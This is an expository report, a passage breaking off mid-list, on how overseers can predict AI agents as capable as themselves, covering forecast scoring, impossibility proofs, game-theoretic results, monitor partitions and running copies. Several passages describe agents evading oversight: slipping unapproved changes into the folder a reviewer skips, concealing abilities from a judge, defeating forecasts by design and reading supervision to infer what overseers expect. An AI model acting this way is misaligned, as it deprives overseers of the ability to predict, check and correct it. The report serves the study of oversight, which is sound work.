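# How Overseers Predict Agents as Capable as Themselves Without Simulating Them

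## What an overseer needs to predict, and what it has to go on

Before a company gives an artificial intelligence (AI) system control of its software or accounts, somebody has to predict what the system will do with them. This report calls the system the agent and whoever makes the prediction the overseer, which may be a person, a team or another AI model. An overseer far more capable than the agent can often work through the agent's problem and see what the agent will do. An overseer that is only as capable as the agent would need about as much thought as the agent each time, so it has to find ways of predicting that leave out most of the agent's reasoning.

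Chess is the usual illustration. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players than the program, so they could not predict each of its moves unaided. They could still predict with some confidence that it would beat any of them.

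Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an online reference entry on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), turns the example into a general rule. In domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The rule does not apply to a game as simple and closed as noughts and crosses, where everyone can learn the best play and a stronger player cannot surprise them. It also assumes that the predictor works without machine aid, since anybody with a copy of Deep Blue could run it to find its move. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, trace the name to a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who had in mind the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence,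 and his editor rejected it, saying that nobody could write it.

Vingean uncertainty is the state of being unsure of a capable agent's next move but confident of the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that the two are compatible. An observer playing chess against Deep Blue writes down probabilities for its next move in every position. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those same probabilities. The observer therefore assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet expects to do far better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the move the observer thought best, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer's forecast of the result depends on the fact that Deep Blue selects its moves to win, which the move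 probabilities leave out.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a local friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict each turn but is sure of arriving. He has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city, but he doesn't need a street map or the starting point. If he doubts the friend's wishes or competence, he also has to doubt that they will arrive, and overseers of AI agents are often in that position. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats Vingean uncertainty as already present wherever an AI system outperforms people in its field.

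Studies of chess fit the principle. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted chess concepts new to human players from AlphaZero, a superhuman program that learned chess by playing itself, and taught them to four grandmasters. If even grandmasters had new concepts to learn from AlphaZero, they could hardly have predicted all its moves. But stronger players can't exactly predict weaker ones either. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the strongest versions of the chess engine Leela matched human moves at most 46 percent of the time, and one strong version scored 40 percent whether the humans were near-beginners or good club players. Knowing how a player tends to play helps prediction in a way that general strength cannot replace. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*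 (2024), a model that learned from human games did better than Leela, and its first choice matched the human's move 55.7 percent of the time.

An overseer and an agent are equally capable when they perform about equally well across the relevant tasks, given equal computing time. Deep Blue's example doesn't rule out an overseer predicting every move of an equal, because doing so would not make the overseer any stronger than it already was. The overseer may still be unable to do it, since two players of the same rating often choose differently in the same position, and some proofs show that equals cannot always predict each other. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a program designing a smarter successor cannot check what the successor would do in every scenario, or the successor would not be smarter. Between equals, such a check involves no contradiction, but it takes as much thinking as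 the agent does in every scenario.

### Four things to predict

How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its repository, the shared store of its source code, and assigns it a ticket to fix a bug that prevents customers with an apostrophe in their names from logging in. The agent is a language model running in a loop with a program that executes the commands the model writes and returns the results to it as more text. The model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

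An overseer might try to predict the agent's exact action, such as the next command or every character of a patch. This is hard partly because the agent's output can vary by chance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature governs how the software picks each token. At zero, it in theory takes the most likely token; above zero, it makes a weighted random draw. A forecaster that gets each token right 99 percent of the time, independently of the rest, will get a whole 200-token patch right only about 13 percent of the time. Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how servers process several users' requests together, and which requests share a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation barely affects tokens with a probability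 near 0 or 1 and matters most between 0.2 and 0.8, so a forecast is most vulnerable to it where the model was close to undecided. Some researchers still train for exact prediction. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), agents learn to list their own next several actions and are trained to match the actions they actually took.

Predicting a class of action is easier than predicting exact tokens. For example, an overseer might predict whether the agent will edit a test file or open the file that holds the passwords. Thousands of different token strings count as editing a test file, so most of the randomness in wording doesn't matter, and the agent's choice between kinds of conduct can be fairly regular. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's underlying belief from its answers to questions about probability, then used that belief to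 predict decisions the researchers had held back. For highly capable models, the concordance ranged from 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that a forecast puts in the right order.

An outcome is the state of affairs when the agent has finished, such as whether customers can log in. Vingean confidence applies to outcomes, but only when the agent is good enough to count on, as the friend at the wheel was. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents built on three leading models from the start of 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks need changes across several files. The agents succeeded on 35, 27 and 22 percent of the tasks, so nobody could have confidently predicted the outcomes from the agents' goals alone. Even a correct prediction of the outcome doesn't show how the agent will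 reach it. A forecast that all the tests will pass would be correct whether the agent's patch repairs the login or deletes the failing test.

The last target is a rate over many cases, such as the share of the next thousand tickets on which the agent will disable a test. The overseer doesn't need to predict which tickets those will be. If the true rate is 2 percent, an overseer with no insight into the agent can use a record of a thousand past tickets to get an estimate that will usually fall between 1 and 3 percent. The method fails when the behaviour is so rare that the record contains no instance of it, or when the new tickets differ from the old ones.

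These targets have no fixed order of difficulty. If an agent begins every ticket by listing the files, an overseer can predict its first action perfectly, even if the ticket's outcome is hard to predict.

### What the overseer can see

An overseer may have any of the following to go on.

- Past behaviour is the record of what the agent did in earlier cases, such as its commands, its patches and the results.
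- Written reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.
- Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output; activations are the intermediate numbers it computes on one particular input.
- Training data is the text, and the tasks with their rewards, from which the model learned.
- The ability to run copies means that the overseer can start the same model on an input of its own choosing and watch.

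Few overseers have all of these. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by what they can obtain. Black-box access gives them inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. Grey-box access gives them the records of a deployment, including the prompts in force and the log of the agent's actions, but not the model's weights. White-box access gives them the weights, the training data and details of the training process. If the company with the login problem rents its agent from a developer, it is a typical grey-box case because it can look up every command the agent ran but cannot inspect the model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, source code and the developer's internal test results in a separate "outside-the-box" category. It also reports that outside assessors often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

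White-box access does not settle every question about behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate logical uncertainty with a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes. A person may know every part of the machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. An overseer with a complete set of weights is in much the same position.

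One solution is to simulate the agent, which means predicting it by carrying out its computation. An overseer can do this by running a copy, which requires a machine and the agent's weights (or a developer willing to run them) but no understanding of what the copy is doing. Or it can reason through the same steps in its own head, which requires ability comparable to the agent's. Vinge's principle concerns only this unaided reasoning. In a comment below Arbital's entry, a reader asks whether a person could predict Deep Blue by working through its calculations on paper. In principle they could, but they would be running a copy by hand, far too slowly to predict even the first move before the game ended.

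Yudkowsky's passenger does neither. Nor does someone predicting which face a coin will show after a hundred minutes if it starts at heads and is turned over once a minute. A hundred is even, so the coin will show heads, and they can work this out without picturing each turn.

### Scoring a forecast

The right score for comparing prediction methods depends on what the overseer is predicting. Accuracy, the share of forecasts that come true, is misleading for uncommon behaviour. If the agent disables a test on 2 tickets out of 100, an overseer who always predicts good conduct is 98 percent accurate but misses both cases.

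Probability forecasts call for other measures, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between forecast and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If an overseer gives an agent success chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 on four tickets, and the agent succeeds on only the first and last, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.16, and the Brier score is 0.225. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25.

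AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the forecasts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. In the example, the successes got 0.9 and 0.6 and the failures got 0.8 and 0.3. Three of the four possible pairings are in the right order and one (0.6 against 0.8) is not, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

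Calibration is a separate virtue. It means that, of the events a forecaster calls 80 percent likely, about 80 percent happen. Arbital notes that a forecaster who has learned nothing about Deep Blue is still certain to be well calibrated if they assign 5 percent to each of its 20 legal moves.

Kaddour and colleagues found that an overseer as capable as the agent can do much better on one of these measures than another. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex in both roles. Overseers that read the finished patches gave them an average 73 percent chance of success, but only 35 percent succeeded. Their AUROC was 0.58. Overseers that saw only the task and the repository, before any work began, reached 0.62, though with 100 tasks the uncertainty ranges for both figures extend to 0.5 or below. A standard statistical rescaling removed nearly all of the overconfidence, cutting the average gap between stated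 probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot raise the AUROC, and an overseer corrected this way would estimate the number of failures fairly accurately while still being poor at identifying which patches fail.

Estimates of rare behaviour need a separate error measure. Suppose an overseer estimates that the agent will leak a password on 1 ticket in 10,000, but the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The two rates differ by only 0.0009, and the mistake worsens the Brier score by less than a millionth. Over a million tickets, however, the company would expect 100 leaks and have about 1,000. Multiplicative error captures this with the ratio of the two rates, here a factor of 10. An estimate of 1 in 100 would be wrong by the same factor in the other direction.

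## Proofs that equal agents cannot always predict each other

Vinge's principle is about a weaker predictor and a stronger agent. A different argument, from the theory of computation, shows that prediction between equals also has limits. Its only assumption is that the agent can work out the overseer's forecast and then do something else.

### The contrarian agent

Suppose the company with the login bug has a forecasting program. The program takes an agent's complete code and ticket, and prints "yes" if the agent will edit a test file and "no" if it won't. A programmer can build an agent that defeats the program as follows.

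1. The programmer puts a copy of the forecasting program inside the agent.
2. The agent obtains its own source code. Any program can do this, by a standard technique called quining.
3. When a ticket arrives, the agent runs the forecasting program on its own code and that ticket.
4. If the forecast is "yes", the agent leaves the test files alone. If it is "no", the agent edits one.

The forecasting program either prints a wrong forecast about this agent or never prints one. Repairing the program doesn't help, because the programmer can build a new contrarian around the repaired version. Mathematicians call this method diagonalisation, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every real number. Cantor described a number that differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on down the diagonal.

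Making the forecasts partly random helps only a little. Given enough time, the contrarian can work out which answer the forecaster is more likely to give and do the opposite, even though it can't predict the forecaster's random choices. The forecast is then right at most half the time.

This holds even when the agent is no cleverer than the overseer. The overseer can also have the advantage, since it knows what the agent will do if it runs the agent to the end. But they can't both have the advantage, because if the overseer waits to see what the agent does while the agent waits for the overseer's forecast, neither ever finishes. Memory causes a similar problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties of reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner, points out that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment and so cannot store a complete model of it.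 An overseer with the same amount of memory as the agent would likewise have no room left after storing a complete copy of the agent's state.

### Adding a time limit

Real agents work to a deadline. Suppose the agent gets 60 minutes of computing time per ticket and the forecasting program needs 50 minutes on the same kind of machine. The contrarian can run the program on itself and use the remaining ten minutes to do the opposite of the forecast. If the program needs the full 60 minutes, the contrarian runs out of time and the argument fails. But the overseer could have run the agent in that time. So no forecasting program can be right about every agent with a 60-minute budget and also be much faster than running them.

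The general version is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965. Let f(n) and g(n) be two time limits for inputs of length n. In the modern form of the theorem, if f(n) × log f(n) grows more slowly than g(n), then g(n) steps are enough to solve some yes-or-no problem that no program can solve in f(n) steps. With n³ steps, for example, a program can solve problems that no program can solve in n² steps. The proof constructs a program that treats its input as the code of another program, runs that program on the same input for a limited number of steps, and outputs the opposite answer. The log f(n) factor accounts for the extra steps one machine needs to simulate another.

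An overseer with no more computing time than the agent therefore has no shortcut that works for every agent, though it may have shortcuts for many. For example, if an agent lacks permission to write to the test folder, an overseer can predict in a second that the agent won't edit a test file there, however long it thinks.

### Rice's theorem

Overseers often want to know about everything an agent might ever do, rather than what it will do with one ticket. Such questions ask whether a program's behaviour has a certain property. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if the property is non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it, no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. Behaviour here means which output, if any, the program produces for each input, since it may run forever on some. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and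 Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI safety.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it prints a customer's password on at least one input. For any program X, one can build a program Y that runs X to the end and then prints a password. Y leaks the password if and only if X stops, so a checker that was always right about leaks could be used to determine whether X stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

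The theorem rules out only a single checker that works for every program, on every input, however long the program runs. It covers what programs do, not features of their text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. It does not prevent an overseer from proving that one particular program never leaks a password. It also does not apply to whether an agent will edit a test file in the next hour, because running the agent for an hour always settles that.

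The theorem does not apply to a machine with finite memory, since an overseer could in principle check every state the machine can reach. In practice, that may take far too long. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results on how hard such checks can be. Verifying even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. For an idealised version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the same task is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory it needs can grow exponentially. These results also describe the hardest cases, and a given network may be much easier to check.

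### Two players who try to outguess each other

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), proved that prediction can also fail between players who, unlike the contrarian agent, only want to win a game. In their example, matching pennies, players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they don't. Oversight can take the same form. If an overseer has time to review only one of two folders each day, an agent trying to make an unapproved change unnoticed will use the folder it expects the overseer to skip.

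When the prize is a dollar, the game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, each player picks heads or tails at random with equal probability. Neither can predict the other's next choice, but each can predict the probabilities, and Foster and Young count that as success.

They then replace the dollar with prizes that people value differently. A wins an ice cream cone if both pennies show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. B's prizes are a Coke and a bag of chips. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's. Suppose that, for A, winning on heads is worth 3, winning on tails is worth 2 and losing is worth 0. If A thinks B will play heads with probability p, then playing heads is worth 3p to A on average, and playing tails 2(1 − p). These are equal only when p is 0.4. A should always play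 heads if p is 0.41 and always play tails if it is 0.39, so A has a reason to randomise only if the forecast is exactly 0.4.

A is almost never exactly indifferent between actions. A's forecast depends on A's initial beliefs and the record of play, and after ten rounds only finitely many records are possible, so A can have only finitely many forecasts. A's tastes could take any value in a continuous range, so the chance that they make A exactly indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero.

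Both players therefore choose heads or tails with certainty, and a good forecaster would predict that choice. If A is about to play heads, B foresees it and plays tails. If A foresees that, A switches to tails, so B switches to heads, and A goes back to heads. No pair of choices makes both forecasts right, so in every round at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

The economist James Jordan had already used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead.

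- The game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), apart from a small random amount that chance adds to each payoff once, before play begins. Each player sees only their own payoffs, though both know the range of possibilities.
- In every equilibrium of the original game, both players have to use all their actions some of the time.
- Both players are perfectly rational, always choosing the strategy with the highest expected payoff given their forecasts. They can be as patient as one likes, as long as they value later rounds a little less than earlier ones.
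- They learn about each other only by watching what the other does. They may start with any beliefs and use any learning rule.

A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts shrinks to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. The theorem is that if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict. Play also fails to settle near a Nash equilibrium.

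To prove this, Foster and Young suppose that both players do learn, so that at some point they forecast each other accurately for many rounds in a row. Either player can roughly break even by tossing a fair coin, and one player's gain is nearly the other's loss, so neither can expect to win much. If one player were almost sure to choose heads, the other would foresee it and expect a larger win. Both must therefore be randomising throughout those rounds. They would do so only if they were exactly indifferent between heads and tails, and the payoffs that allow this have probability zero.

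Several of these assumptions fit AI oversight poorly. An overseer that can read the agent's weights or run a copy of it isn't limited to watching its actions. The proof also relies on players who switch abruptly between two actions when one becomes slightly better, and a language model that samples its tokens at random may not do this. On most tickets, the agent gains nothing by surprising the company. The theorem applies best to an overseer that can only observe behaviour and an agent that is trying to avoid detection, though even then the agent might be the player who fails to learn.

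Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may see regularities that the players can't exploit. If each player forecasts from how often the other has played heads so far, and plays the best response to that forecast, the long-run frequencies in games like matching pennies approach the equilibrium. An observer could then forecast the share of heads over a thousand rounds, even though neither player can forecast the other's next move.

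### Forecasts that stay true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani answered him for the case of prices, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon answered him for the case of elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog.

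*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) of predictions that affect their own targets, explains the answer with a response function R. If the forecaster publishes p, the result is R(p), so the forecast is correct when R(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point. Suppose that p and R(p) both lie between 0 and 1 and that R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. The graph of R then runs unbroken from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal where R(p) = p at some point. If the forecaster publishes the value of p at that point, the forecast comes true.

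For example, suppose the company forecasts the share of tickets on which its agents will skip the slow tests. Reviewers check more closely when the forecast is high, so the agents skip the tests less often. Let R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p be the actual share when the published forecast is p. If the company publishes a forecast of 60 percent, the agents skip the tests on only 30 percent of tickets. If it publishes 30 percent, they skip them on 45 percent. Solving p = 0.6 − 0.5p gives p = 0.4, so a published forecast of 40 percent comes true.

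The company could also find this value by trial and error. If it publishes the latest result as its next forecast each time, its forecasts are 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25 percent, and the distance from 40 halves at each step. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives a general condition under which only one fixed point exists. Any change in the forecast must change the result by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change. When people react more strongly, the forecasts may swing back and forth without settling. There may also be several fixed points, in which case the forecaster's choice among them helps determine the result.

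The contrarian agent makes every forecast wrong because its reaction isn't continuous. Its chance of editing a test file is 1 when the forecast is below 50 percent and 0 otherwise, so the chance never equals the forecast. If the chance instead fell continuously from 1 to 0 as the forecast rose from 45 to 55 percent, a forecast of 50 percent would be correct. But this fixed point would be no more useful than a coin toss, with a Brier score of 0.25. Fixed points are more useful for forecasting rates, because knowing that a rate will be 40 percent helps the company plan its reviews.

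A fixed point may also be hard to find. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. An overseer of AI agents has an easier job than an economist in one respect, because it can show the agent different forecasts and measure its reactions. This works only if the agent reacts the same way in real use.

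Public forecasts can make play more regular even in games like matching pennies. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster have all the players choose their actions using the same public forecast from an approximately calibrated algorithm. The frequencies of the players' joint actions then approach a mixture of Nash equilibria. Like the outside observer's forecast, this result applies to the frequencies of moves and not to single moves.

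### Mutual prediction with random answers

Another way around these proofs starts from a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. They proved that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using.

Two players have a grain of truth if each gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses, and this condition is hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defect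 from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same type, so both players can have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may be a strategy that neither has considered. A player who reasons about a set of opponents usually has to be more complex than any of them, so two such players tend to fall outside the sets of opponents they consider.

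Leike and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program will output 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This permission to randomise deals with the contrarian. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong, and always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, the case in which random answers are allowed. Every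 reflective oracle must answer this program's question yes half the time.

Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the set. Players who know the rules of the game can therefore have a grain of truth about each other. If the players also have to learn the rules, always making the best reply to their current beliefs may keep them from trying the actions that would correct a mistaken belief. They end up close to a Nash equilibrium if they all use Thompson sampling instead, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work to any game that a computer can represent.

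This result is compatible with Foster and Young's because the two are about different agents. Foster and Young draw payoffs from a continuous range, and almost all numbers in such a range cannot be computed by any program. The players in Leike and colleagues' construction are programs, possibly with access to the oracle, and there are few enough of these that a player can give each one a nonzero probability. AI agents are also programs, so the positive result is closer to their situation in this respect.

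However, no overseer can build the oracle, because a program can only approach the oracle's answers over time and cannot compute how close it is. The proofs also don't guarantee that the players will learn quickly enough to be useful. Even a perfect oracle would give each of the contrarian's two options a 50% chance.

### Two recent theories of oversight

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, bases a theory of evaluation on which inputs an evaluator can tell apart. Inputs that look the same to the evaluator belong to one cell, so it has to give them all the same verdict. The cells together make up the evaluator's partition. One partition is finer than another if it separates every pair of inputs the other separates, and more.

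In Mahran's example, a judge looks at worked solutions to problems but reads only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning may be valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible solutions, but the judge can distinguish only ten. The judge tests agents by sending each one a solution and accepting any reply that has the same final answer. An agent that also reads the reasoning can pass by always returning a valid solution with that answer, but an agent that reads only the answer can give the same replies. An agent that misreads 8 as 3 fails because it gives the same reply to both digits, which the judge can tell apart.

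Passing the test shows that the agent can detect at least as much as the judge, but no test the judge can grade would show that it detects no more. An overseer that believes an agent is its equal therefore can't confirm from behaviour alone that the agent isn't more capable. It also can't treat poor results as a sign of concealment, because a detector that flagged every failure would flag the honest agent that misreads 8s and miss the agent that is hiding its ability to read the reasoning. Adding a monitor helps only if it can distinguish inputs that the existing monitors can't. A monitor that reads only the reasoning can do this, but a second copy of the same judge can't.

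The theory leaves out much of what real overseers face. It assumes that an agent's reply depends only on the current input (including any random seed), but a coding agent may keep notes from one ticket to the next. Passing guarantees the minimum only if the judge tests every relevant pair of inputs, which nobody can do with all possible prompts. The theory also places no limit on how hard the agent's rule for turning input into a reply is to compute. And a language model that can copy its prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt from every other, even if it understands none of them. A finer partition is therefore not the same as greater capability. Mahran expects that agents built in different ways will usually each distinguish some inputs that the other cannot, and this is probably true of many equally capable pairs.

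The idea of a partition still explains a limit on forecasts. Suppose some tickets look identical to the overseer but not to the agent, and the agent edits tests on 30 percent of them. The overseer's best forecast is 30 percent for each ticket. It can be right about the rate but can't tell on which tickets the agent will edit tests.

Gumbau Mezquita's paper reaches more sweeping conclusions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it takes to mean a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own code without limit. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. On having one AGI supervise another, the paper argues that a weaker supervisor will have blind spots, while one strong enough to have none is itself an AGI that needs supervising,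 so a chain of supervisors always ends with one that nobody has checked.

Gumbau Mezquita goes further than the theorem allows in concluding that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. The theorem rules out a method that works for all systems, but it still allows proofs about particular ones. For example, a simple program that adds a new greeting to its list every day, and can print only greetings, keeps changing, yet its author can prove that it will never print a password.

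The argument about blind spots also makes the strong assumption that the verifier's choice of inputs is fixed in advance. For any verifier that inspects a finite set of inputs, the paper constructs a system with that set built in, which behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. An overseer could instead check 300 tickets picked at random from those the agent has handled. If the agent misbehaved on 1 percent of all the tickets it handled, the overseer would have only about a 5 percent chance of missing every case. Much rarer misbehaviour can still escape such checks, as it can with any record of past tickets.

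Many overseers also have an easier task than the one in the theorem. A developer decides when to change a model's weights and can test each new version before releasing it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system can in principle be checked, and that whether a particular system will fail is an empirical question.

### What the proofs leave open

The diagonal argument constructs one agent that a given forecasting method fails to predict. It doesn't show how common such agents are, and a company that buys a coding agent has little reason to expect one whose purpose is to falsify forecasts. Foster and Young's theorem covers almost all payoffs in games like matching pennies, and they extend it to many games that need not be zero-sum. The theorem doesn't show that an agent is hard to predict when it gains nothing by surprising the overseer. We need experiments to find out how predictable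 ordinary agents are.

A contrarian can defy a forecast that it will edit some test file as easily as a forecast of its exact command, so asking a coarser question isn't enough by itself to make it predictable. Coarser questions help when defying the forecast would work against the agent's own goals. An agent that is trying to fix the login has no reason to leave it broken just because the overseer expects it to succeed. Coarser questions also help when the overseer is predicting a rate and the agent's individual choices vary in ways that average out.

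Keeping a forecast secret can stop the agent from reacting to it, but an agent that has the overseer's method and data can work out the forecast for itself. This is a particular risk when the two are copies of the same model, since the agent can consider what it would predict in the overseer's place. The overseer can protect its forecasts by using information the agent doesn't have. It also has to be careful how it acts on them, because an agent that notices closer supervision can infer what the overseer expects. Using a forecast to choose which finished patches to review reveals less than using it to decide how closely to watch the agent while it works.

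## Predicting by running a copy of the agent

Even a weak overseer can start a second copy of the agent on the same ticket and watch what it does, and none of these proofs rules this out. The difficulties are practical, and the first is putting the copy in exactly the situation the agent will face.

### What an exact copy needs

Suppose the company wants to know every command its coding agent will run on the login ticket. A copy of the agent is certain to run the same commands only if everything that affects the output is the same for both.

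- The copy needs the agent's weights. A company that rents its agent has to ask the developer to run the copy, and has to trust that the developer won't update the model in between.
- It needs the same inputs. These include the company's standing instructions and any notes the agent has kept from earlier tickets, as well as the ticket itself.
- Its tools have to return the same results. If a download times out for the agent but not for the copy, they read different text from then on and may go on to do different things.
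- The software has to make the same random draws when it picks tokens, and the servers have to do the arithmetic in the same way, which batching can prevent even at temperature zero.
- The rest of the world has to be in the same state, including the web pages the agent will read and the changes its human colleagues are making to the code.

An overseer may be able to give a copy the same weights and ticket as the agent, but seldom the same random draws, so the copy's run is a sample of what the agent might do. Suppose the agent disables a test on 30 percent of its attempts at a certain ticket. There is a 70 percent chance that one run of the copy won't show this, and about a 3 percent chance that none of ten runs will. Even from a thousand runs, the overseer would learn only that the chance is about 30 percent, not whether the agent will disable the test this time.

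### Time and money

If a copy starts at the same time as the agent and runs at the same speed, it reaches each command when the agent does, so the company gets no warning. The company can make the agent wait until the copy has finished, but if the ticket takes an hour, this delays the fix by an hour. By then the company might as well review the copy's patch and use that, but it would then be inspecting finished work rather than predicting what the agent will do.

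The copy can also run faster. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. If the agent spends the whole hour generating tokens, a copy running at that top speed finishes in 24 minutes and gives 36 minutes' warning. If the agent spends half the hour waiting for tests to run, which fast mode doesn't speed up, the copy takes 42 minutes and gives only 18 minutes' warning. The overseer needs some of that time to read what the copy did. If the company also runs the agent in fast mode, the copy no longer finishes ahead of it.

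Anthropic's standard price for these models is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A ticket that uses 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens therefore costs $20, and running a copy of the agent on every ticket doubles the bill. If a hundred agents each handle 100 tickets a month, an overseer with only as much computing power as one agent can rerun just 100 of the 10,000 tickets. If the agents disable a test on 2 percent of tickets, the overseer will see about two of the 200 cases. That gives it a rough estimate of the rate (two cases in 100 runs are compatible with a rate from about 0.2 to 7 percent) but almost no warning about particular tickets.

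Predicting rare behaviour takes far more runs. If the agent misbehaves at a rate p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when np equals ln 20, or about 3. After n clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n clean runs in a row would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

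By this rule, bounding the rate at one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. At $20 each, those runs would cost $60 million, and at an hour each, they would take 1,000 copies running around the clock about four months. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the overseer would then need 4.7 million runs to reach the same bound. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same mix of tickets the agent will really face, which rules out running a million variations on one ticket. Overseers can try to avoid doing so many runs by extrapolating to events that haven't occurred in any run, or by computing probabilities from the weights without any runs.

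### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer about to release a model has no record of how the model behaves in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to produce a substitute record at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

1. The researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the model already in use, after removing identifying information.
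2. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader (an older model, GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions) labels each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind.
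5. After the release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

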